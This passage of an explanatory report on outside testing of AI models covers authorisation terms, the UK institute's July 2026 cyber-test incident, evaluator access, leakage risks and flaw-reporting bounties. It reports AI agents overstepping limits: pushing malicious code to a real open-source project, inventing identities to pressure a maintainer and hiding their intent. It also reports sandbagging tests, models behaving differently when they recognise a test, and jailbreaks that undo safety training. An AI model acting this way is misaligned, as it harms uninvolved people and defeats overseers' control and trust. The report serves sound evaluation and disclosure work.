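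The wrong doses that the pharmacist found are the flaw most likely to poison a child, but they would probably count as hallucination or harmful output, which a typical policy excludes. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving companies in the sample. They found that most incidents concerned the content that AI systems produced, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

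Companies can reasonably exclude some of these flaws from bounties, because almost anyone can get a chatbot to state a falsehood and paying for each one would be too expensive. But the scope of a policy often defines both what the company will pay for and what it permits people to test. A company that removes jailbreaks from the scope to save money may also remove legal protection from everyone who looks for them. Companies could solve this at almost no cost by keeping two separate lists.

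### What a complete authorisation covers

A tester needs answers to six questions before she begins. The table applies them to the medicines chatbot.

| Term | Question | Possible answer for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Which products, versions and accounts may she test? | The current chatbot, through a test account, until 30 June; not the patient database |
| Methods | What may she do to them? | Ordinary questions and jailbreaks, up to 5,000 messages a day; no automated agents with internet access |
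| Data handling | What may she collect, and when must she delete it? | Made-up patients only; keep transcripts encrypted and delete them after the retest |
| Stopping rules | When must she stop, and who can make her? | If a real patient's record appears, or if either side's safety contact asks |
| Reporting duty | Whom must she tell, and how soon? | The deployer and the developer, within one day if a child could be hurt |
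| Right to publish | When may she publish, and what may the company remove? | After 90 days, fixed or not; only patient data and working attack code may be removed |

The answers have to be specific. If the company permits only "reasonable testing", the pharmacist won't know whether 5,000 messages a day is too many until the company suspends her. The stopping rules and the right to publish need the most care, because a company could use either to end an awkward investigation. One safeguard is to require the company to give a written reason for any order to stop, and to let the tester publish the fact that she received the order.

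### Permission by policy, contract or law

A public policy is the only practical way for most volunteers to get permission. Anyone who meets the conditions can start without applying, and the company doesn't have to guess who might find a problem. But the company can change the policy when it likes, and it is unlikely to give strangers more than ordinary access.

A contract can provide much more. As a trusted partner, AISI can test models with the developers' filters against hacking switched off, which no company would offer to the public. A contract can also settle who sees what. When AISI and Anthropic later investigated a test that went wrong, they agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group would see redacted ones. But the developer chooses whom to sign with, so a tester who hopes for access to its next model has a reason to be lenient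 about the current one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that even AISI, a government body, has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

Legislation can bind an unwilling developer, and it can protect testers from prosecution, which no company can do. But it takes the longest to change and applies only within a country's jurisdiction. An official policy statement, like the Justice Department's, is quicker to issue, but a later administration could withdraw it.

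A tester may need permission from more than one source. The pharmacist could use the deployer's public policy for the chatbot, sign a contract with the developer for direct access to the model, and still depend on the law if her questions produced something illegal to possess. Policies and contracts can waive only the rights of those who agree to them.

### The UK institute's July 2026 test

AISI had the developers' permission for the test that made this limit obvious. It gave AI agents a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters and left the agents connected to the internet so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker.

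AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had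 left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. An alert about traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, led AISI's security team to the agents, and the institute ended all the runs. It found no real-world harm from them, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

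AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI (2026) returned to whether a written prohibition would have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was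 a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. With all 16 statements added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers separately asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number of attacks to three in 25. A clear rule made a large difference, and AISI should have had one. Operators would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might work better than in a summary. But three in 25 is still far too many when the target belongs to a stranger. A human tester can usually follow a written list of forbidden targets, but when the tester is running an AI agent, network controls must enforce the rules of engagement too.

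More than one model behaves this way. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated challenges and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models more often recognised that their alignment was being tested.

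Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day in October and judged its model's behaviour severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame the institute. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too raised the lack of purpose-built monitoring. Martin seems right about the monitoring. AISI had general security monitoring, which eventually caught the traffic, but nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked. The behaviour had begun on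 25 July, three days before the alert.

### What testers owe to people who never agreed

Anthropic could let AISI remove its filters, but neither Anthropic nor GitHub could consent on the maintainer's behalf to a campaign of deception. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The maintainer deserves most of the credit for the attack's failure, but the test still made him deal with malicious code and a group of invented people.

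The first duty to people in his position is to keep the test from affecting them. AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its tests.

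A model may recognise that a sealed imitation of the internet is fake. In 89% of runs of the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated, which makes it hard to know how the model would act outside a simulation. Testers might therefore reasonably want some real internet access. They could let agents download the tools they need but block them from posting, sending messages or opening accounts. If an experiment needs an unsuspecting human target, the organisers should recruit volunteers who have agreed to receive such approaches at some point.

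When containment fails, the tester should tell the people affected. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted, and published its account a week after the alert. It also began checking past tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why these checks are needed. It describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's first search found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected, one of them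 about seven months after the incident.

It is less clear who should pay for the damage in such cases. The Record noted that the run of incidents had raised questions about liability. A safe harbour from the developer would not resolve them, since it does not stop outsiders who were harmed from suing. A contract between developer and tester could at least specify which of them will compensate outsiders, so that a maintainer with a damaged project does not have to wait while the two organisations argue about whose agent caused the damage.

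AISI acted in good faith throughout its test, so a safe harbour that required only good faith would have covered it. The conditions in the 2024 proposal are better because they also forbid harming users and disrupting systems. For tests that use agents, they should also require the tester to show, before the first run, what the agent can access and who will monitor it.

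## What outsiders need to see, and how access is kept secure

The pharmacist who found wrong doses in the medicines chatbot only had to type questions and read the answers. An outsider needs more access to find out whether the same model could explain how to make a poison if its safeguards failed. Developers have reason to refuse, because anything they show an outsider could leak. The dispute over access is about which questions about a model justify that risk and how far security measures can reduce it.

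### What each form of access reveals

Queries show only what a model does with the inputs a tester thinks to try, and when she gets a refusal, she may not know whether the model or a separate filter produced it. Finding rare failures also takes many queries. If a model gives a wrong dose once in every 100 answers, she must repeat the question about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) recommends showing evaluators how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If an answer depends on one word, such as "teaspoon" or "tablespoon", a single query then gives the error rate.

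A refusal also hides whether the model knows the answer. Evaluators can find out by testing a *helpful-only* version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This shows what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. Evaluators can also compare it with the normal version to measure how much protection the safeguards provide.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. This text can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to do a task or avoided it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered the test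 questions correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt the good result. Reasoning text is still imperfect evidence. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

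*Fine-tuning* is a short period of extra training on examples the evaluator chooses. It shows whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it, a difference the evaluator could easily miss otherwise. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues describe an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She couldn't rule this out by comparing its answers to made-up conservatives and liberals, however many she tried. With access to activations, she could train a simple program to guess a user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though the program might be too weak to find it.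 *Gradients*, which measure how small changes would affect the output, let a computer search for attacks systematically instead of by trial and error.

The *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator can run any analysis she likes on the developer's servers but cannot take the weights away. They list the same possible techniques for this arrangement as for full access, except that she cannot copy the model. Evaluators could therefore work without their own copy of the weights, which developers most fear losing, if developers built tools flexible enough for the analyses. Designing those tools is still a research problem.

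Information about training helps explain where a behaviour came from. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's seemingly impressive ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. People had already posted many TikZ animals online, and outsiders could not check whether the model had trained on them. For the medicines chatbot, the training data might show that the Swahili errors came from badly translated leaflets.

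Company documents, such as internal test reports, show whether the developer already knew about a problem and what it did next. They also help evaluators avoid repeating work. Staff can explain odd results and supply working code, which matters because developers may spend weeks finding the right settings for fine-tuning. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their plan. But help from staff can make an evaluation less independent. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and accept that they will rediscover some things the developer already knows.

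### The case against relying on queries

At the start of 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models relied almost entirely on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot prove that there are none. Queries also reveal little about the cause of a failure, so the developer may train the model on the examples that failed and leave the underlying problem in place.

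The evidence about attacks is more mixed. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with full access to open models, then tried them on the closed ones. This shows how useful gradients are, but also that outsiders could break the closed models without seeing inside them. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks, including handwritten prompts, work well against language models. But they argue that white-box and black-box attacks find different flaws, since gradient searches often produce gibberish that no person would think to try. White-box methods could not prove that a model was safe either, because nobody had found a way to analyse a large model thoroughly.

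*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Query tests work on models of any design, are easy to repeat, expose fewer secrets and measure how the system behaves in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

Better use of queries can also change results substantially. OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process and write improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. That estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising problems it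 can solve without opening up its models, but the measurements come from AISI and METR. An evaluator with little time or money may learn more by improving the test than by studying activations.

### Models that recognise tests

Queries lose one of their main advantages if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because they no longer measure how it behaves in practice. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't make this comparison.

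Reading a model's reasoning text may not be enough, because the model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview's activations 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its reasoning text. Anthropic also used a technique called *steering* to suppress the internal patterns associated with test recognition in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased.

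Apollo therefore wants evaluators to get, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning text, activations, fine-tuning and model versions with reduced safeguards. If a developer's own testers use steering, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool. Apollo would apply the same principle to other forms of access, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need them.

Apollo would use this access itself, but the o3 experiment is good evidence that test recognition can change behaviour. The evidence doesn't establish Apollo's stronger claim that evaluators must assume test recognition always affects black-box results. Signs of test recognition appeared in 52% of the GPT-5.5 sandbagging samples, but only 6.5% of the time in Mythos Preview's activations. Steering can also mislead, because pushing a model's internal values away from their usual range might cause misbehaviour for unrelated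 reasons. Evaluators could check for this by making equally large changes in random directions. The case for deeper access applies mainly to tests for deception and similar behaviour, where a model might act better because it suspects a test.

### How much access is appropriate

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels and matches each to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

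| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, helpful-only version, reasoning text, filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Outline of training data, standing instructions, details of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | AL1 plus tool settings and internal test methods | AL2 plus detailed training data, full test reports and transcripts |
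| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor update or low-risk model | Large gain in capability | Step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
| Code standard | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access before release, including activations and gradients "as appropriate", which leaves room for argument about what access is enough. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning text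 of both where it exists.

Charnock and colleagues place activations and gradients at AL3 because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Apollo wants regulators to treat such access as state of the art for loss-of-control tests. The difference matters because developers can keep the standard low by all refusing access if "state of the art" depends on what they have already allowed.

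Access in practice has often fallen short of AL1. Evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find only obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper model access can make up for some of the lost time, since word probabilities give precise results from fewer queries. Extra documents can't help much if evaluators don't have time to read them. No leading developer appeared to have shared more about its training data than AL1 requires. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful, but METR would need to see those results to check it.

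Labels for types of access can also mislead because researchers define them differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues usually count it as grey-box access (partial access to a model's internals), and Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate "outside-the-box" category with documents and training data. An evaluation report should therefore list exactly what the evaluators could see and for how long.

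### What can leak

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a model still in development, to approved outside researchers. Someone then published the complete model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses this case to show how a developer can expose a model by accident. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, the developer can't revoke their access as it could with a stolen password.

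Smaller disclosures can also reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. An evaluator who works for several developers might accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees may pose a greater risk of such leaks, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

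Both the findings and the access given to evaluators can be dangerous. A transcript might contain a working jailbreak or details about a pathogen, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

Evaluators have secrets to protect too. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train the model to pass them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine's pollution controls worked. They define the conflict using sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

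P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

Training data is often both information the owner wants to keep private and information the evaluator needs. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information also overlaps with what the owner needs (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). For example, a developer may want to watch an evaluator's queries to check that she follows the rules, but the queries would reveal her test. The Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' queries without permission. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator using a developer's servers could verify that the developer had kept a promise not to do so.

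### Ways to keep access secure

Evaluators can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, so that the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear sites. Working on site gives evaluators a lot of flexibility, but it costs more than remote access and makes it hard to hide a test from the developer.

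A secure remote environment lets the evaluator analyse the model without downloading it. In one proposed version, she gets a mock model and mock data, which she uses to write and debug her test. The developer then runs the test on the real model. This protects the weights, but the developer has to read and approve her code before running it. Even without sharing the weights, a developer may reveal enough for someone to reconstruct them, so it may have good reasons to refuse some requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over these refusals, which would also make it harder for the developer to use security as an excuse.

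*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. For instance, the evaluator who runs an experiment should not be able to approve removing files from the secure environment. Developers can also limit each account to what its user needs, make accounts expire automatically and record what people do with them. These measures take staff time, though a single contact person can reduce the burden. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 with such safeguards.

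Privacy-preserving computation could eventually protect both developers and evaluators. A *secure enclave* is an isolated part of a computer chip that can run a test while keeping the model and the test questions private. One demonstration ran only a standard benchmark and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Developers might one day use such cryptographic methods to prove that the model they submitted for testing is the one customers use. So far, proposals for audits based on these proofs have assumed that the developer can see the whole audit.

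Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that would see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A simpler first step is to give every model version an identification number, so evaluators can at least say which version they tested.

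### Using the RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues developed an access–risk matrix through workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project supported by Google. The matrix rates how much each form of access (rows) contributes to each risk (columns). "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings therefore don't measure how likely an attack is.

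Suppose an evaluator asks to fine-tune the model behind the medicines chatbot to find out whether its refusals hide knowledge of poisons. This request falls under "Model Internals (Write)", which is permission to change the model. The table gives the ratings for this type of access and some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

| Risk | Rating | What could happen | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
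| Model theft | Medium | Someone copies the weights with the safety training removed | Block exports, log sessions |
| Capability reconstruction | Not applicable | – | – |
| Model manipulation | High | Someone adds harmful training examples or a hidden trigger | None listed |
| Safeguard bypass | High | Fine-tuning removes the model's refusals | Isolate fine-tuning, limit testing time |
| Weaponisation | High | Someone uses a hidden trigger to cause harm | Vet evaluators, report dangerous abilities quickly |
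| Accidental exposure | Medium | An experiment has unforeseen effects | Use a secure environment, train staff |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | A thief uses the evaluator's login to gain wider access | Require security keys, limit permissions |
| Lasting access | High | The login still works after the project and allows more changes | Make logins expire automatically |

The lack of controls against manipulation is serious because manipulation is one of the main dangers of letting someone change a model. The developer could remove much of this risk by giving the evaluator a separate copy that no customer uses. Any hidden trigger she added would disappear when the developer deleted the copy. The copy would still be dangerous while it existed, because successful fine-tuning would make it willing to explain how to make poisons. The developer should therefore keep it in an isolated environment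 and let the evaluator take out her scores, but no weights or recipes.

Refusing the request would not remove every risk. Hurel and colleagues also rate ordinary queries as high risk for bypassing safeguards, and anyone with an account can send them. The developer would avoid the dangers of a modified copy, but it would release the model without an outside check on whether a thief could easily restore the knowledge of poisons.

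## How independent researchers find and report flaws

Most independent researchers use the same product as ordinary customers and know nobody at the company that made it. When they find a flaw, they have to convince strangers that it is real and serious. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre of MIT said that researchers often email the developer and never hear what happened, or shame the company on social media. Neither approach ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

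### Finding and reproducing a flaw

Testers tend to look in the same places. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, write that most testing covers only English and concentrates on the model, neglecting the people and software around it. A pharmacist who asks a medicines chatbot about children's doses in Swahili is therefore more likely to find something new than someone repeating a well-known jailbreak. Public contests can make this worse by drawing many people to the problem the organisers chose. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, which would not reward the pharmacist for reporting a wrong dose.

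Once the pharmacist has a suspicious answer, she has to check whether she can get it again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a correct dose one time and a wrong one the next. A screenshot shows that an error happened once, but the company also needs to know how often it happens, which can be measured in two ways.

The first is the error rate across different questions. The pharmacist's 30 wrong answers to 200 Swahili questions give a rate of 15%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 21%. Even with no errors found in English, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

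The second is the error rate when she repeats one question. Suppose she asks a failed question 50 times, each in a new conversation, and gets 20 wrong answers. An employee who tried it once would have a 60% chance of seeing a correct dose and might close the report. With five tries, the chance of seeing no error falls to about 8% (0.6⁵). She can then change one detail at a time, such as the medicine or the child's age, to learn which conditions produce the error.

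### The standard flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposed a standard report for AI flaws. Longpre and Appel summarise the report's main fields in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The table fills in these fields for the medicines chatbot.

| Field | The pharmacist's entry | Why it matters when answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| System | Medicines chatbot, website version 4.2, in Swahili | Another version or language may have a different error rate |
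| Timestamps | 14 June, 09:10 to 16:40 UTC | Staff can find the conversations in their logs and check which settings applied |
| Description | Some answers say "tablespoon" where the dosing guide says "teaspoon", which triples the dose | Staff can tell the flaw from harmless changes in wording |
| Steps to reproduce | The 200 questions, word for word, each in a new conversation | Earlier messages can change later answers |
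| Frequency | 30 of 200 wrong in Swahili, 0 of 200 in English; one question wrong 20 times in 50 | Staff know how many times to try, and have a baseline for testing a repair |
| Policy violated | The deployer's promise that doses follow the standard guide | Staff can decide which of many possible answers count as failures |
| Tags | Medical; children; physical harm; no attacker needed; may affect other products | Staff can rank the report and find related ones with different wording |

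The frequency field is the biggest change from ordinary software reports, because many software bugs appear every time someone follows the steps that trigger them. Longpre and Appel recommend it for any flaw in a model's output. Without it, a company can't tell a one-off answer from a failure that affects one parent in seven.

The pharmacist should keep what she saw separate from her guesses about the cause. She may suspect that the training data included a badly translated leaflet, but she can't check. Researchers raised the same problem about early versions of FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026. The form in those versions had a section on the causes of a flaw, which outsiders often cannot know.

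### What FLARE-AI changes

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a non-profit that maintains security catalogues. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight shared reports with other organisations. Only two collected information on whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent. Many AI researchers didn't know that these systems existed.

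A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is kept as evidence, so if the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

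The result is a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it without sending it to anyone, or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model she named. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so there is no central collection of unrepaired flaws for thieves to steal. Without copies, however, it cannot detect when several people report the same flaw, so each recipient has to work that out alone.

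There is little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. These sessions exposed problems such as confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they leave that to future research.

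### Duplicates and severity

The company that receives a report has to sort it, a process called triage. Staff first check whether they already know about the flaw. In software, two reports are usually duplicates if one code change would fix both. Duplicates are harder to identify in AI, where hundreds of differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with small variations could overwhelm a reporting system, and suggested comparing the reports' meaning instead of their exact text.

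Under the bounty rules for its ordinary software, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. That is reasonable for code, but a second report of an AI flaw often adds information. If two pharmacists reported the same error with different medicines, the company would learn that the flaw was broader than the first report showed. Staff should merge duplicate reports and keep the data from each, even if the company pays only once.

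Next, staff decide how serious the flaw is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The combined score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If an attacker gains nothing new, the level is zero. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have scored highly in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that vulnerability.

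A scale built around attackers cannot rank the dosing error, because the error needs no attacker. FLARE-AI instead uses two ratings, one for harm to an individual and one for harm to society, because a flaw that seems minor for each person can be severe when millions of people encounter it. Knowing how often a flaw occurs also helps in rating its severity. If 1,000 parents a week ask the chatbot for a dose in Swahili, an error rate of 15% means about 150 wrong answers a week.

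Developers usually grade reported flaws themselves, and they have a reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic stated that it had received no report of a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The government and Anthropic may have been looking at different evidence, but without agreed criteria nobody else could tell which was right. In an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, by contrast, participants submitted reports with statistical evidence and an independent panel settled disputes over them, according to Longpre and colleagues.

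### What bounties pay for

Longpre and Appel want developers to extend bounties beyond security holes to flaws in safety and trustworthiness, and some have begun to. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. The dosing error might qualify.

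The 50% threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes serious attacks. A message that hijacks one agent in ten would still have 1,000 victims if a criminal sent it to 10,000 people.

Bounties for jailbreaks are mostly private and narrow in scope. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of harmful biological questions in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one desktop product, and offered $25,000 to the first person to get past the safeguards on all five questions with a single prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Both companies choose the participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google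 Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Companies publish more about the rewards they pay for reported flaws than about what they learn from them. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records that its first invitation-only event for finding AI flaws, in Tokyo, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts Google's total for AI-related reports at $890,000, but neither total shows how dangerous the flaws were.

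A bounty programme in which testers find nothing is also hard to interpret. The blog Security Point Break (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 330 hours or so, which is about a week's work for ten full-time testers. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone could use them at scale.

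Rewards also influence how people work. If only the first report earns money, researchers have a reason to hurry and to hide their work from one another. If only a universal jailbreak earns a reward, they may not report a partial one, which is presumably why OpenAI allows smaller awards for partial success. The typical reward may also be far below the maximum. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large increase in OpenAI's security rewards in November 2026, with extra money for high-quality reports. When the journalist Quinn looked at the same programme, it had rewarded 417 bugs, and the average payment over the previous three months was $591, so a researcher who spends a week on a careful report might earn less than the minimum wage.

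### Floods of poor reports

Payment also attracts people who submit reports regardless of quality, and AI has made plausible reports very easy to write. Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in autumn 2026 because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Google plans to announce a new format in early 2027. GitHub has split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

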